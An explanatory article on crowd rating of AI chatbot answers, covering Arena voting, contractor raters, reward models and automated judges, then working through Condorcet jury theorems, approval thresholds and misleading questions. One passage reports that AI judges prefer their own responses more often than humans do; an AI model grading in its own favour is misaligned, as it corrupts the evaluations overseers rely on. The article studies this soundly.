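# Can non-expert crowds judge AI answers? Majority votes, accuracy thresholds and the problem of measuring raters

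## Who rates AI answers, and what it means for a rater to be accurate

Crowd rating of AI answers means asking many people to judge what a chatbot wrote and pooling their verdicts, usually by counting votes. AI companies use it to compare models, train them and check the software that grades them. A rater is anyone who judges an AI answer. Many raters are non-experts, meaning they have no training in the subject of the question. For example, someone who never studied pharmacology may have to decide whether a chatbot described a drug interaction correctly.

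An argument from 1785 gives some reason to hope that votes from people who could not have answered a question themselves can show whether an AI answered it correctly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) recounts, the Marquis de Condorcet argued that a large enough majority is almost always right, provided that its members err independently and each is right more than half the time. Applying this argument to AI answers requires verdicts that can be right or wrong and a way to tell how often a rater is right. Much of what companies collect as human feedback does not obviously provide either.

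### Where the verdicts come from

The best-known public source of ratings is Arena, a website formerly called LMArena. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 82 million votes and more than 10 million monthly users. A user types in a question and reads answers from two anonymous models. Arena instructs users, in *How It Works*, to decide which answer "best fits your needs". The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the user votes. Anyone may take part because the company believes, according to its *FAQ*, that good evaluations reflect lived experience and "not just expert opinion".

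Contractors do similar work for pay. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents about the people who help improve OpenAI's models, some of them on projects with more than ten thousand contractors. On one project, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticise the responses, checking for flattery among other things. The rules forbid them to consult a chatbot while they do this, and people have lost the job for doing so. Thousands of people also rate answers for Google, on subjects that include medicine, architecture and astrophysics, according to a Guardian report quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025).

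Some of these people do have relevant training, and the industry has been hiring more of them. Scale AI, which began with mass labelling of text and images, gradually took on better-paid contractors with doctorates and nursing degrees, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025), and its competitor Mercor now concentrates on finding experts. Outlier, a gig-work platform, has courted journalists, according to Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025). But chatbots take questions on every subject, and a nurse who rates an answer about contract law is a non-expert on that question.

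### What companies do with the verdicts

The most visible use is ranking. Arena turns its votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It assigns each model a strength, choosing the strengths that best fit all the votes at once. The predicted chance that one model beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. For the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on the ranking, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1,503. On the usual scale for such scores, a 24-point gap means that voters would choose the higher-ranked model in about 53 of 100 direct contests, ties aside.

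Verdicts also shape the models. In training on human feedback, developers commonly fit a reward model, a program that scores answers to questions, so that the answers people preferred score higher than the alternatives. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score well. A reward model can also be used in place of human voters. Arena's *AutoEval Scores* uses one trained on millions of votes to give a new model a provisional rank in under an hour, with a rank correlation above 0.98 with the human result. How far a developer may go to please voters became an issue in April 2025, when Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model on Arena's site. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's complaint that Meta should have made clear that the version was customised "to optimize for human preference".

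Human votes also serve as the standard for automated judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. *Decentralized Arena* (2026), a system that pools these automated verdicts, reached up to 97% correlation with human judgements across 66 models. In September 2026 Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. This could be bias, but a strong model might also favour its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) investigates this question using mathematics, factual questions and code, because either preference can be defended on subjective tasks. High agreement with human votes shows that a judge predicts those votes, but if the voters share a mistake, a judge that copies them perfectly will make it too.

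### Correct, better, and to one's taste

People use the word "rating" for three different tasks. Suppose someone asks two chatbots at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. One correctly answers, in a single line, that it boils at roughly 70°C. The other says 90°C and adds friendly advice on cooking at altitude.

A rater who is asked whether the 90°C answer is correct can be factually right or wrong. A rater who is asked which answer is better must first decide what "better" means, and a climber who wants recipes might choose the answer that includes them even though its figure is wrong. A rater who says they like the friendlier tone is expressing a taste. They may be insincere, but no fact about boiling water could make them mistaken. A vote can therefore be accurate only when the question has a factually correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls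 decisions that can be factually correct or incorrect "correctness-apt" and restricts the majority argument to them.

A comparison between two answers can measure either correctness or preference. If exactly one answer is correct and the instruction is to pick the correct one, the vote is a correctness verdict. If both answers are wrong, even a flawless choice of the better one leaves the user with a wrong answer. Ties are also ambiguous, since, as Arena notes, a tie may stand for two strong responses or two weak ones. When the instruction is to choose whatever fits one's needs, the vote alone doesn't show which task the voter performed. LMArena's introduction to the site describes human preferences as "subjective, diverse, and complex", and IT之家 reminds readers of its weekly report that the scores reflect preference and don't test absolute ability. NVIDIA advises using its *Arena*, an unrelated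 tool for the same kind of voting, when the judgment is subjective and there is no ground truth.

In a large test published in July 2026, Arena found only a weak positive correlation across models between the score for factual accuracy and the score from human votes. It sampled about 170,000 contests between two answers, extracted more than two million factual claims from the answers and had AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim was true. The test excluded opinions, such as "The current president is doing a good job", and fiction. It included statements such as one about the default setting of a function in PyTorch, a programming library, even though most voters would not know whether it was true. Arena's explanation for the weak correlation is that a model that declines to say anything informative makes no false claims but loses the vote, while a long answer full of facts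 looks thorough and may win despite its errors.

This is good evidence that ranking models by preference is a poor substitute for ranking them by accuracy. It is weaker evidence about the voters, because the correlation is between models' overall scores and doesn't show how often people noticed an error and voted for the answer anyway. Arena also averages over all claims in an answer, so a wrong date in an aside counts as much as a wrong conclusion.

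### Counting a rater's mistakes

Verdicts on correctness are easy to tally. For example, one rater might approve or reject each of 100 AI answers, of which 70 are correct and 30 are wrong.

| | Rater approves | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| All answers | 68 | 32 | 100 |

*Rater accuracy* is the share of a rater's verdicts that are correct, over a stated set of questions. Here the rater correctly approved 56 answers and correctly rejected 18, so accuracy is 74 of 100, or 74%. The *hit rate* is the share of correct answers that the rater approves, here 56 of 70, or 80%. The *false approval rate* is the share of wrong answers that the rater approves, here 12 of 30, or 40%.

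A rater's overall accuracy can hide how few errors they catch. A rater who approved everything without reading would score 70% on this set. Another, who approved 68 of the correct answers and 22 of the wrong ones, would score 76%, compared with 74% for the rater in the table, but would stop only 8 wrong answers instead of 18. The rater in the table is therefore the better choice for catching errors. For the same reason, the common modern version of Condorcet's theorem requires more than good overall accuracy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's courtroom example, each judge must be right more often than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent.

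The three numbers fit together in one formula. If c is the share of AI answers that are correct, h the hit rate and f the false approval rate, then

accuracy = c × h + (1 − c) × (1 − f).

With the figures above, the rater's accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74. If the same rater judges a weaker AI that gets only 30 of 100 answers right, accuracy falls to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66, even though the rater is no worse at recognizing right or wrong answers. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know which questions and answers the rater judged.

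*Chance level* is the accuracy of random guessing, which is one half with two options and 1/k with k options. Some paid raters may do no better. One contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox of paying no attention and choosing at random, or else picking the worst output on purpose. A rater who can tell good answers from bad and deliberately picks the worst will score below chance.

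All of this requires someone to know which 70 answers are correct. The *reference label* is the verdict treated as correct when scoring raters, and it may come from a proof, a test, an expert or a consensus. A mathematical proof establishes that an answer is correct, but most other labels rest, at least indirectly, on someone's judgement. For Arena's accuracy ranking, *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a claim as factual if it is true according to verifiable information from credible internet sources. AI agents check the claims.

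The choice of raters also matters. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined pairs of answers that both ordinary crowdworkers and screened experts had compared. Even among the 2,885 pairs on which each group was unanimous, the two groups preferred opposite answers 9.2% of the time. Three automated judges all agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, so a claim that a judge "agrees with humans" depends on which humans the researchers hired. Both groups still ranked the six models in the same order, because their differences largely cancelled out in the averages. This gives some support for using either group to rank the six models, but not for relying on either to decide whether a particular answer is right.

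*Inter-rater agreement* is how often raters give the same verdict, whether or not it is correct. Researchers often report it because it needs no reference labels, but high agreement doesn't show that raters are accurate. Two raters who approve everything agree 100% of the time and let through all 30 wrong answers. Low agreement is also ambiguous. The two experts who judged each pair of answers in Jha's data disagreed 50.1% of the time about which was better, but people can differ on that without either having made a mistake.

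### Checking an answer and producing one

People can sometimes judge answers to questions they could not answer themselves, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Most people asked for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 would need a long search or would give up. Given 83 and 97, they could check the answer with a minute of multiplication. They don't need to trust the AI or be good at number theory. They only need a procedure that anyone can carry out and that gives a different result for a wrong answer.

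Most questions that people put to chatbots have no such procedure. Raters can look things up, but Arena says votes may not reflect accuracy, partly because checking facts by hand is slow and labour-intensive. Looking things up also doesn't reliably help. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues showed participants long answers from a version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and told them that it was usually but not always correct. Participants could then research the claims online, and one group also received structured research guidance from the same model. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

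One likely cause, named in the title, is that people who expect an answer to be right tend to favour whatever supports it. A wrong answer on a technical subject usually contains many true statements, so a search will find support for parts of it, and a non-expert may miss the error in the rest. If the added confidence leads raters to approve more answers, this kind of research raises both the hit rate and the false approval rate.

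## How majority voting amplifies accuracy, and what the threshold is

A rater who cannot check an answer properly may still be right somewhat more often than wrong, perhaps because they half remember something from school or notice that a figure looks too large. One such verdict is unreliable, but Condorcet's theorem gives conditions under which the majority verdict of many such raters is very likely to be right.

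### Condorcet's theorem

The theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, concerns a choice between two options, exactly one of which is correct. It assumes that every rater has the same probability p of being right, and that p is greater than one half. It also assumes that the raters' errors are independent, so that one rater's mistake on a question does not make another's more likely. If both assumptions hold, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the number of raters grows. An odd number of raters rules out ties.

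Take three raters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, because any one of the three may be the one who errs. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, or 64.8%. For n raters, the formula adds up terms of the same kind:

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

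Here k is the number of raters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of n.

Adding two raters to a group of three raises the majority's accuracy from 64.8% to 68.3% when each rater is right with probability p = 0.6. The new raters can change the verdict only if the original three split two to one. The original majority is wrong by one vote with probability 0.288, and both new raters are right with probability 0.36, so they correct a wrong verdict about 10.4% of the time. The original majority is right by one vote with probability 0.432, and both new raters are wrong with probability 0.16, so they overturn a right verdict about 6.9% of the time. The difference is the gain of 3.5 percentage points. In a group of any size, an extra pair of raters is p/(1 − p) times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to overturn a right one, so it helps whenever p is above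 one half.

The majority's accuracy approaches certainty because of the law of large numbers. Over many independent trials, the share of successes settles near the probability of success. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) illustrates this with a fair coin, which might well land heads 60 times in 100 tosses and 530 times in 1,000. The surplus over the expected number of heads grows from 10 to 30, but it shrinks from 10% to 3% of all tosses. If raters are right 60% of the time, the share of correct votes settles near 60%. The majority errs only when that share falls below 50%, which hardly ever happens with enough raters.

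How many raters are enough depends on how far p lies above one half. The share of correct votes typically strays from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), its standard deviation. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, one half must lie about 1.645 standard deviations below p, which gives

n ≈ 2.71 × p(1 − p)/(p − ½)².

For 99% reliability, 5.41 replaces 2.71.

| Accuracy of each rater | Raters for a majority that is right 95% of the time | Raters for 99% |
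|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 15 | about 30 |
| 60% | about 65 | about 130 |
| 55% | about 270 | about 540 |
| 51% | about 6,800 | about 13,500 |

Halving raters' margin above 50% accuracy, from 10 points to 5, roughly quadruples the number of raters needed for the same reliability. By List and Goodin's exact calculations, a majority of 101 raters is right 97.9% of the time when each rater is 60% accurate, but a majority of 1,001 is right only 73.7% of the time when each is 51% accurate. If clearer instructions raised accuracy from 51% to 55%, a company that pays for each vote could buy some 6,500 fewer votes per question for the same reliability.

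### Why expertise drops out

The formula depends only on the number of raters and their accuracy. A pharmacist and someone who never studied pharmacology contribute equally to a vote if each is right 60% of the time on the questions asked. A majority vote among 65 people of either kind would be as accurate as a single expert who is right 95% of the time.

It also doesn't matter how raters reach the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can be equally accurate for different reasons. One rater may remember the leaflet from a medicine packet, while another notices that the chatbot contradicts itself. This variety helps because people who reason differently are less likely to make the same mistakes.

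The theorem doesn't require any individual to be highly accurate, but expertise still matters in practice because training is one of the main things that raise accuracy. The theorem also doesn't show that non-experts are right more than half the time. *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* (Goodin and Estlund, 2004) considers whether voters meet that threshold in elections. Voters know little about public affairs, but simple cues may still guide them well, and it is hard to see how ignorance alone could make them do worse than guessing. However, voters who all rely on one misleading source could easily do worse. The same reasoning applies to raters. Someone who knows nothing about a drug interaction will be right about half the time, and would do worse only if a mistaken belief or impression led them to the wrong answer.

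The independence assumption is at least as demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conclusion that a large group's majority is nearly certain to be right is untenable for almost all real groups, because people share evidence that sometimes misleads them. The more modest conclusion that larger groups tend to do better is, in its view, easier to defend.

### At and below one half

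Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state that if every rater is right exactly half the time, so is the majority, however many people vote. If every rater is right less than half the time, adding raters makes the majority less accurate, and its accuracy approaches zero. For example, when each rater is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three raters and about 5% of the time with 65.

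Such a vote is still informative, because its result should change the probability that an answer is correct. A vote is uninformative only when the raters are right exactly half the time. Anyone who knows that the 65 raters have 40% accuracy can choose the opposite of the majority's answer and be right about 95% of the time. Similarly, the contractor who deliberately picked the worst output would be a useful rater for a company that knew about it.

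In the book chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that systematic incompetence is unstable, because a person who discovers that they are usually wrong can normally become competent by reversing all their judgments. This is a fair reply to the idea that a whole population might be permanently worse than chance, but it is less reassuring about raters who never learn which of their verdicts were wrong.

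Goodin and Estlund use the law of large numbers to infer raters' accuracy from their votes. If a large crowd of independent and equally accurate raters splits 60 to 40, their accuracy on that question must be close to either 60% or 40%. The split shows how far their accuracy is from 50%, but not whether it is above or below.

If the two options were equally likely before the vote and every rater has a known accuracy p, the odds that the majority is right are (p/(1 − p)) raised to the power of its lead in votes. With raters who are 60% accurate, a lead of ten votes gives odds of about 58 to 1, whether the count is 55 to 45 or 505 to 495. Goodin and Estlund find it embarrassing that the proportions carry no weight in the theorem. They respond that nobody knows p in advance. A count of 505 to 495 suggests an accuracy of either 50.5% or 49.5%, with little reason to be confident in one over the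 other. A 70 to 30 split suggests either 70% or 30%, and 70% is easier to believe unless there is some reason to suspect that the question misleads people.

### Raters of unequal accuracy

A version of the theorem still holds when raters differ in accuracy. Owen, Grofman and Feld proved in 1989 that if the raters' average accuracy exceeds one half by some fixed margin, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right, even if some members are worse than chance. *The More the Worst-Case-Merrier* (Karge and Rudolph, 2022) recounts this result and derives how many raters are sufficient in the worst case. If average accuracy is 60%, the majority vote of 185 or more raters is right at least 95% of the time, however unevenly accuracy is spread among them. If all the raters were equally accurate, about 65 would be enough.

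When raters differ in accuracy, adding more of them does not always make the majority more accurate. If one rater with 90% accuracy is joined by two with 60%, the majority of the three is right only 79.2% of the time, so the good rater would have done better alone. Groups of the same size and average accuracy can also have majorities that differ in accuracy. Five raters with 60% accuracy each have a majority that is right 68.3% of the time. If three raters are always right and two are always wrong, the average is again 60%, but the majority is always right. Karge and Rudolph use groups of this second kind to prove that someone who knows only the average accuracy can never be sure that a larger group will beat a smaller one, no matter how large both are.

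Adding raters who are known to be weaker can make the majority vote less accurate, but this is less of a problem when a company draws its raters at random from a large pool. The probability that a randomly chosen rater is right equals the pool's average accuracy, so Condorcet's formula applies with that average in place of p, and more raters help as long as the average is above one half.

A company that knows each rater's accuracy can do better than count heads. Shapley and Grofman show that, for independent raters and two options that are equally likely beforehand, the best possible rule gives each vote the weight

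w = log(p/(1 − p)).

The published proof is credited to *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982). Each vote is weighted by the logarithm of the rater's odds of being right. A vote from a 90% rater multiplies the odds in favour of an option by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a vote from a 60% rater multiplies them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. When votes are independent, these factors multiply, so their logarithms can be added to give the weighted vote. On this scale, one 90% rater counts for about 5.4 raters at 60%. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, which reverses their vote.

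Shapley and Grofman consider a group of five whose members have accuracies of 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60%. Following one of the best members gives 90.0% accuracy. A simple majority gives 87.7%, because the three weaker members sometimes outvote the two stronger ones. The weighted vote gives 92.7%, because it in effect lets the two stronger members decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't. The weaker members therefore improve on the best member's judgment only if the rule keeps them from overruling both stronger ones.

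A small change in one rater's accuracy can change which voting rule is best. With three raters who are 55%, 60% and 70% accurate, the best rule is to follow the third and ignore the others. If the first rater improves to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority of the three. Each rater's weight depends only on their own accuracy, so the other two weights stay the same, but the first two raters now outweigh the third when they agree.

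Weighting votes by rater accuracy requires good estimates of that accuracy, which are hard to get without reference labels. Shapley and Grofman add that in large groups a simple majority may come close to the best rule, which gives companies that count every vote equally some justification.

### Raters who approve too easily

A single accuracy figure is not enough to predict a crowd's accuracy when raters approve or reject answers one at a time. Suppose that raters approve 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. If half the answers are correct, each rater is right 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65% of the time, well above one half. Condorcet's formula with p = 0.65 would predict an almost perfect crowd.

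A large crowd does worse than one rater. About 90% of its members approve any given correct answer and about 60% approve any given wrong answer, so the majority approves almost every answer. Only half the answers in the set are correct, so the majority is right about half the time. With three raters, the majority's accuracy is 66.2%, slightly better than one person's, but it falls to 65.4% with five and about 51% with 101.

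The formula fails here because the raters' errors cluster on the wrong answers. If one rater errs, the answer is probably wrong, so other raters have probably erred too. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore treat correct and wrong answers separately. Within each group, the raters' errors may well be independent, and the theorem then works if the hit rate is above one half and the false approval rate is below it.

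Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, studied the same problem in animals that must decide whether a sound means a predator. They show that when the hit rate and the false approval rate are both above or both below one half, majority voting becomes always right in one case and always wrong in the other as the group grows. Groups can avoid this by using a quorum, a required share of votes that need not be one half but must lie between the false approval rate and the hit rate.

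For the lenient raters above, any approval threshold between 60% and 90% will work with enough votes. If an answer needs approval from 65% of the raters, a large crowd will pass the correct answers, which get about 90%, and reject the wrong ones, which get about 60%. But 65% is close to 60%, so it takes about 260 raters to reject a wrong answer 95% of the time. With a threshold of 75%, about 30 raters are enough.

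A good approval threshold depends on how much evidence each vote provides. Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones. An approval then multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and a rejection divides them by 0.4/0.1 = 4. A rejection is stronger evidence because lenient raters seldom reject anything, and it cancels about 3.4 approvals. If half of all answers are correct, an answer approved by about 77% of raters is equally likely to be correct or incorrect, so 77% is a good threshold.

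Any single vote from these people is therefore informative, as it would be whenever the hit rate exceeded the false approval rate. A simple majority also requires the two rates to lie on either side of 50%, because that is the share of votes it uses as its cutoff. If they don't, the majority verdict can be useless even though every vote carries information.

Raters can also be too strict. If they each approve 40% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, a large group deciding by majority vote will reject nearly everything. Accepting any answer that more than 25% of raters approve would fix this. Marshall and colleagues point out that a rater may have good reason to be strict, for example because approving a false answer would do harm. If raters have already allowed for that harm, also requiring a majority can block nearly every correct answer.

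Very specific claims may produce the same pattern. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a claim that someone ate exactly 139 corn flakes this morning, which seems unlikely even if it is true. Raters may reject a chatbot's oddly exact figure for the same reason, and the hit rate on such answers can then fall below one half even among sensible people.

Moving the bar works only if someone knows the two rates. If the false approval rate were 70% instead of 60%, a bar of 65% would let a large crowd pass nearly every wrong answer. A company would therefore need to test its raters on answers it already knew to be right or wrong, or find a substitute for that test.

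Head-to-head comparison can avoid part of the difficulty. Suppose that exactly one of two answers is correct, and that raters pick the left answer 90% of the time when it is correct and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If everyone sees the same order, a large majority always picks the left answer, even when it is wrong. If the order is random for each rater, every rater has a 65% chance of picking the correct answer, the average of 90% and 40%. The bias then works like independent noise, and Condorcet's formula applies. Shuffling does not reduce biases towards the content of an answer, such as a preference for length, because they apply whichever side the answer is on.

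### When most answers are right

How reliable a verdict is also depends on how many of the answers are correct. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and raters are 80% accurate on both correct and wrong answers. Of 1,000 answers, 900 are correct and 100 are wrong.

| | One rater | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections among the 900 correct answers | 180 | 52 |
| Rejections among the 100 wrong answers | 80 | 94 |
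| Chance that an answer is wrong after a "wrong" verdict | 31% | 64% |

One rater rejects 260 answers, of which only 80 are wrong. An answer this rater rejects is therefore still more likely to be right than wrong, although the rejection raises the chance of an error from 10% to 31%. A majority of five is right 94.2% of the time, but about a third of the answers it rejects are correct. Its approvals are much more reliable, since about 99.3% of the answers it approves are correct.

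The 64% is an average over close votes and clear ones. The starting odds of an error are 1 to 9, and each rejection multiplies them by 4 while each approval divides them by 4. In a vote of three to two for rejection, two pairs of votes cancel, so the chance of an error is 31%, the same as after a single rejection. A vote of four to one for rejection raises it to 88%, and a unanimous rejection to 99%. A company that records only the majority verdict loses the difference between these cases.

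Shapley and Grofman note that unequal starting odds call for a special majority, one larger than half. Here the rule that makes the fewest errors overall is to reject an answer only if at least four of the five raters do. Compared with a simple majority, this rule raises accuracy from 94.2% to 96.8% by cutting the number of correct answers rejected from 52 to 6. But the raters then catch only 74 of the wrong answers instead of 94. For questions about drug doses, where a missed error could injure someone, a company might reasonably prefer the simple majority and have an expert review every rejected answer.

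### More than two options

Raters sometimes choose among several answers, for example when four chatbots give four different dates for a treaty. Since no answer might reach half the votes, the usual rule is plurality, under which the answer with the most votes wins. List and Goodin extend Condorcet's theorem to this case. They require each rater to be more likely to vote for the right answer than for any particular wrong one. If the raters also vote independently and with the same probabilities, the right answer is more likely to win than any other, and its chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of raters grows.

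Individual raters can thus be right far less than half the time and a large enough group will still usually pick the right option. A wrong option is less likely to win when the wrong votes are spread over many options. In one of List and Goodin's examples, each rater chooses among five options, picking the right one with probability 30%, three wrong ones with probability 20% each and the last with probability 10%. The right option gets the most votes, with no tie, 36% of the time with 11 raters, 65.3% with 51 and 98.0% with 301.

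The crowd is weaker when one wrong option is nearly as popular as the right one. With three options at 40%, 35% and 25%, where the 40% option is right, List and Goodin find that 101 raters succeed 69.2% of the time and 1,001 succeed 96.5% of the time. What matters is the lead over the strongest rival. If a is the probability of a vote for the right option and b the probability of a vote for a single strong rival, the estimate for 95% reliability becomes

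n ≈ 2.71 × (a + b − (a − b)²)/(a − b)².

For 40% against 35% this gives about 810 raters. With only two options, it reduces to the earlier formula.

Asking raters to rank all the options can make the same crowd more accurate. List and Goodin compared several voting rules for 51 raters and three options, where each rater had a 40% chance of favouring the right option and a 30% chance of favouring each of the others. The right option won 66.6% of the time under plurality voting, 76.0% under the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, and 77.5% under the Coombs system, which repeatedly removes the option that most raters rank last. These figures depend on an assumption about how full rankings follow from first choices, and the gap between plurality and the other two rules shrinks to a couple of percentage points when raters favour the right option more clearly.

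With more than two options, the most popular answer can be wrong even when raters do better than chance. Suppose raters are asked to pick the date of a treaty from four options, and they choose the right one 35% of the time, compared with 25% if they guessed. Another 40% of the time they choose the same wrong date, perhaps that of a more famous treaty, and the remaining 25% is split equally between the other two dates. Adding raters then makes the popular wrong date more likely to get the most votes, and with 1,000 raters this happens about 96% of the time.

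## Questions on which most raters are wrong

A misleading question is one that a typical rater is more likely to get wrong than right, like the treaty date that people confuse with a more famous one. Raters can have a good average accuracy even when many questions are misleading. Suppose they are 95% accurate on 60% of the questions they judge and 30% accurate on the other 40%. Their average accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.69. With p = 0.69, Condorcet's formula predicts that a majority of 101 raters is right more than 99.9% of the time, but the majority is actually right on only about 60% of the questions.

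| Raters | Majority accuracy on the easy questions | Majority accuracy on the misleading questions | Majority accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 30.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 21.6% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 16.3% | 66.5% |
| 11 | almost 100% | 7.8% | 63.1% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 1.7% | 60.7% |
| 101 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 60.0% |

Raters already get nearly all the easy questions right, so a larger crowd can gain at most 5 percentage points on those, but it can lose 30 on the misleading ones. Weighted by how common each type of question is, this amounts to a gain of 3 points and a loss of 12, so accuracy can fall from 69% with one rater to 60% with a large crowd.

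As with raters who approve too easily, the formula goes wrong because errors cluster, in this case on the misleading questions. If one rater gets a question wrong, there is a 90% chance that the question is misleading, and the next rater has only a 36% chance of being right.

It is hard to tell from the votes alone that the majority is wrong. A large crowd splits about 95 to 5 on the easy questions and 70 to 30 in favour of the wrong answer on the misleading ones. Anyone who doesn't know this has little reason to doubt a 70 to 30 result, because it looks like a solid majority.

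### Why independence and competence rarely hold together

Condorcet's two assumptions are that voters' errors are independent and that their accuracy is above one half (competence). Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, give an example in which these are hard to satisfy together. Late in 2007, a government asks many economists whether a recession is coming and prevents them from talking to one another. They have all seen the same evidence, which makes the banks look healthier than they are, and they interpret it with similar theories. If one economist is wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, so the others are probably wrong too.

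The economists' errors become independent only if we hold fixed everything that affects all of them, such as misleading evidence or weather that gives them headaches. The remaining causes of error affect only one economist each, such as a quarrel at home. But once we hold the misleading evidence fixed, we can no longer assume that each economist is more likely to be right than wrong. Economists may answer most yes-or-no questions in their field correctly and still get this one wrong.

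The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fundamental tension between independence and competence. We can plausibly assume that raters judge a question independently only if we describe it in enough detail to include all the influences they share, but we can plausibly assume that they are competent only if we describe it broadly, for example as "a factual claim by a chatbot". Raters may be good at judging such claims in general but bad at judging those that repeat a myth they all learned at school.

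### When larger crowds still help

Dietrich and Spiekermann keep the assumption that raters are independent under each fixed set of circumstances, but weaken the competence assumption. Raters may be wrong more often than right on some questions, provided that their accuracy exceeds one half by any given margin at least as often as it falls short by that margin. For example, questions with 70% accuracy must be at least as common as questions with 30%. They also assume that all raters are equally accurate on any given question.

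Under these premises, larger crowds do at least as well as smaller ones, counting only odd sizes, but they don't become infallible. The majority's accuracy approaches

share of truth-conducive questions + ½ × share of neutral questions.

A question is truth-conducive if raters are right on it more than half the time, and neutral if they are right exactly half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these terms in stating the competence-sensitive jury theorem.

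Pairing questions shows why this holds. If raters are 70% accurate on one question and 30% accurate on another, a larger crowd gains exactly as much accuracy on the first as it loses on the second, so its average over the pair stays at 50%. Under the premise, every question that most raters get wrong has such a partner. On any remaining questions, raters are right at least half the time, so adding more of them either helps or makes no difference.

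Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate the premise with raters who are always right on 10% of questions, 80% accurate on 20%, 60% accurate on 35%, 40% accurate on 20%, 20% accurate on 10% and always wrong on 5%. Their average accuracy is only 57%, but the accuracy of their majority vote approaches 65% as the group grows. The raters in the opening example have a higher average accuracy, 69%, but the accuracy of their majority vote approaches only 60%.

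The opening example violates the premise. Raters are 30% accurate on 40% of the questions, which is 20 points below one half, and there are no matching questions on which they are 20 points above it. The easy questions, on which raters are 95% accurate, don't count as matches because a crowd can't gain much on them.

Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a more extreme violation, in which raters are 99% accurate on half the questions and 49% accurate on the rest. Their average accuracy is 74%, but a large enough crowd is right only half the time. Accuracy would fall close to 50% only with thousands of raters, because a majority vote amplifies a one-point disadvantage slowly as the crowd grows. With 101 raters, the majority is still right about 71% of the time. A company that collects five votes per answer could ignore the questions on which raters are 49% accurate and worry about those on which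 they are 30% accurate.

Larger crowds can still be more accurate when the premise fails. If raters are 65% accurate on 80% of questions and 30% accurate on the rest, there are no questions with 70% accuracy to offset the misleading ones, yet the majority's accuracy rises from 58% with one rater towards 80% as more are added. To predict whether a larger crowd will help, a company needs to know how accuracy varies from question to question, not just the average.

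### The best size for a crowd

Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015), in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, used simulations and mathematical analysis to study groups that face a mix of easy and difficult tasks. They found that moderate-sized groups often have higher average accuracy than individuals or large groups. They give two conditions for this: easy tasks are more common than difficult ones, and accuracy on easy tasks is further above chance than accuracy on difficult tasks is below it.

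Suppose raters are 80% accurate on the 80% of questions that are easy and 40% accurate on the rest, which are misleading. One rater is right 72% of the time, a majority of seven 83.1%, a majority of 13 84.0% and a majority of 101 80.4%. Accuracy rises at first because the first few added raters help a great deal on the easy questions. A majority of 13 already gets 99.3% of those right, so adding more raters barely helps. It also gets 22.9% of the misleading questions right, and that share falls as more raters are added.

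The opening example also meets both conditions, but its best group size is one, so the conditions don't guarantee that a group will beat an individual. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, suggests around five to seven randomly chosen members for decisions such as which diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms. That is a sensible default for someone who expects a few misleading questions and can't tell which they are, but the best number depends on the mix of questions.

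Small crowds also get most misleading questions wrong. They do better than large crowds only because a small random group sometimes includes a majority who are right. In the example above, 13 raters get more than three-quarters of these questions wrong.

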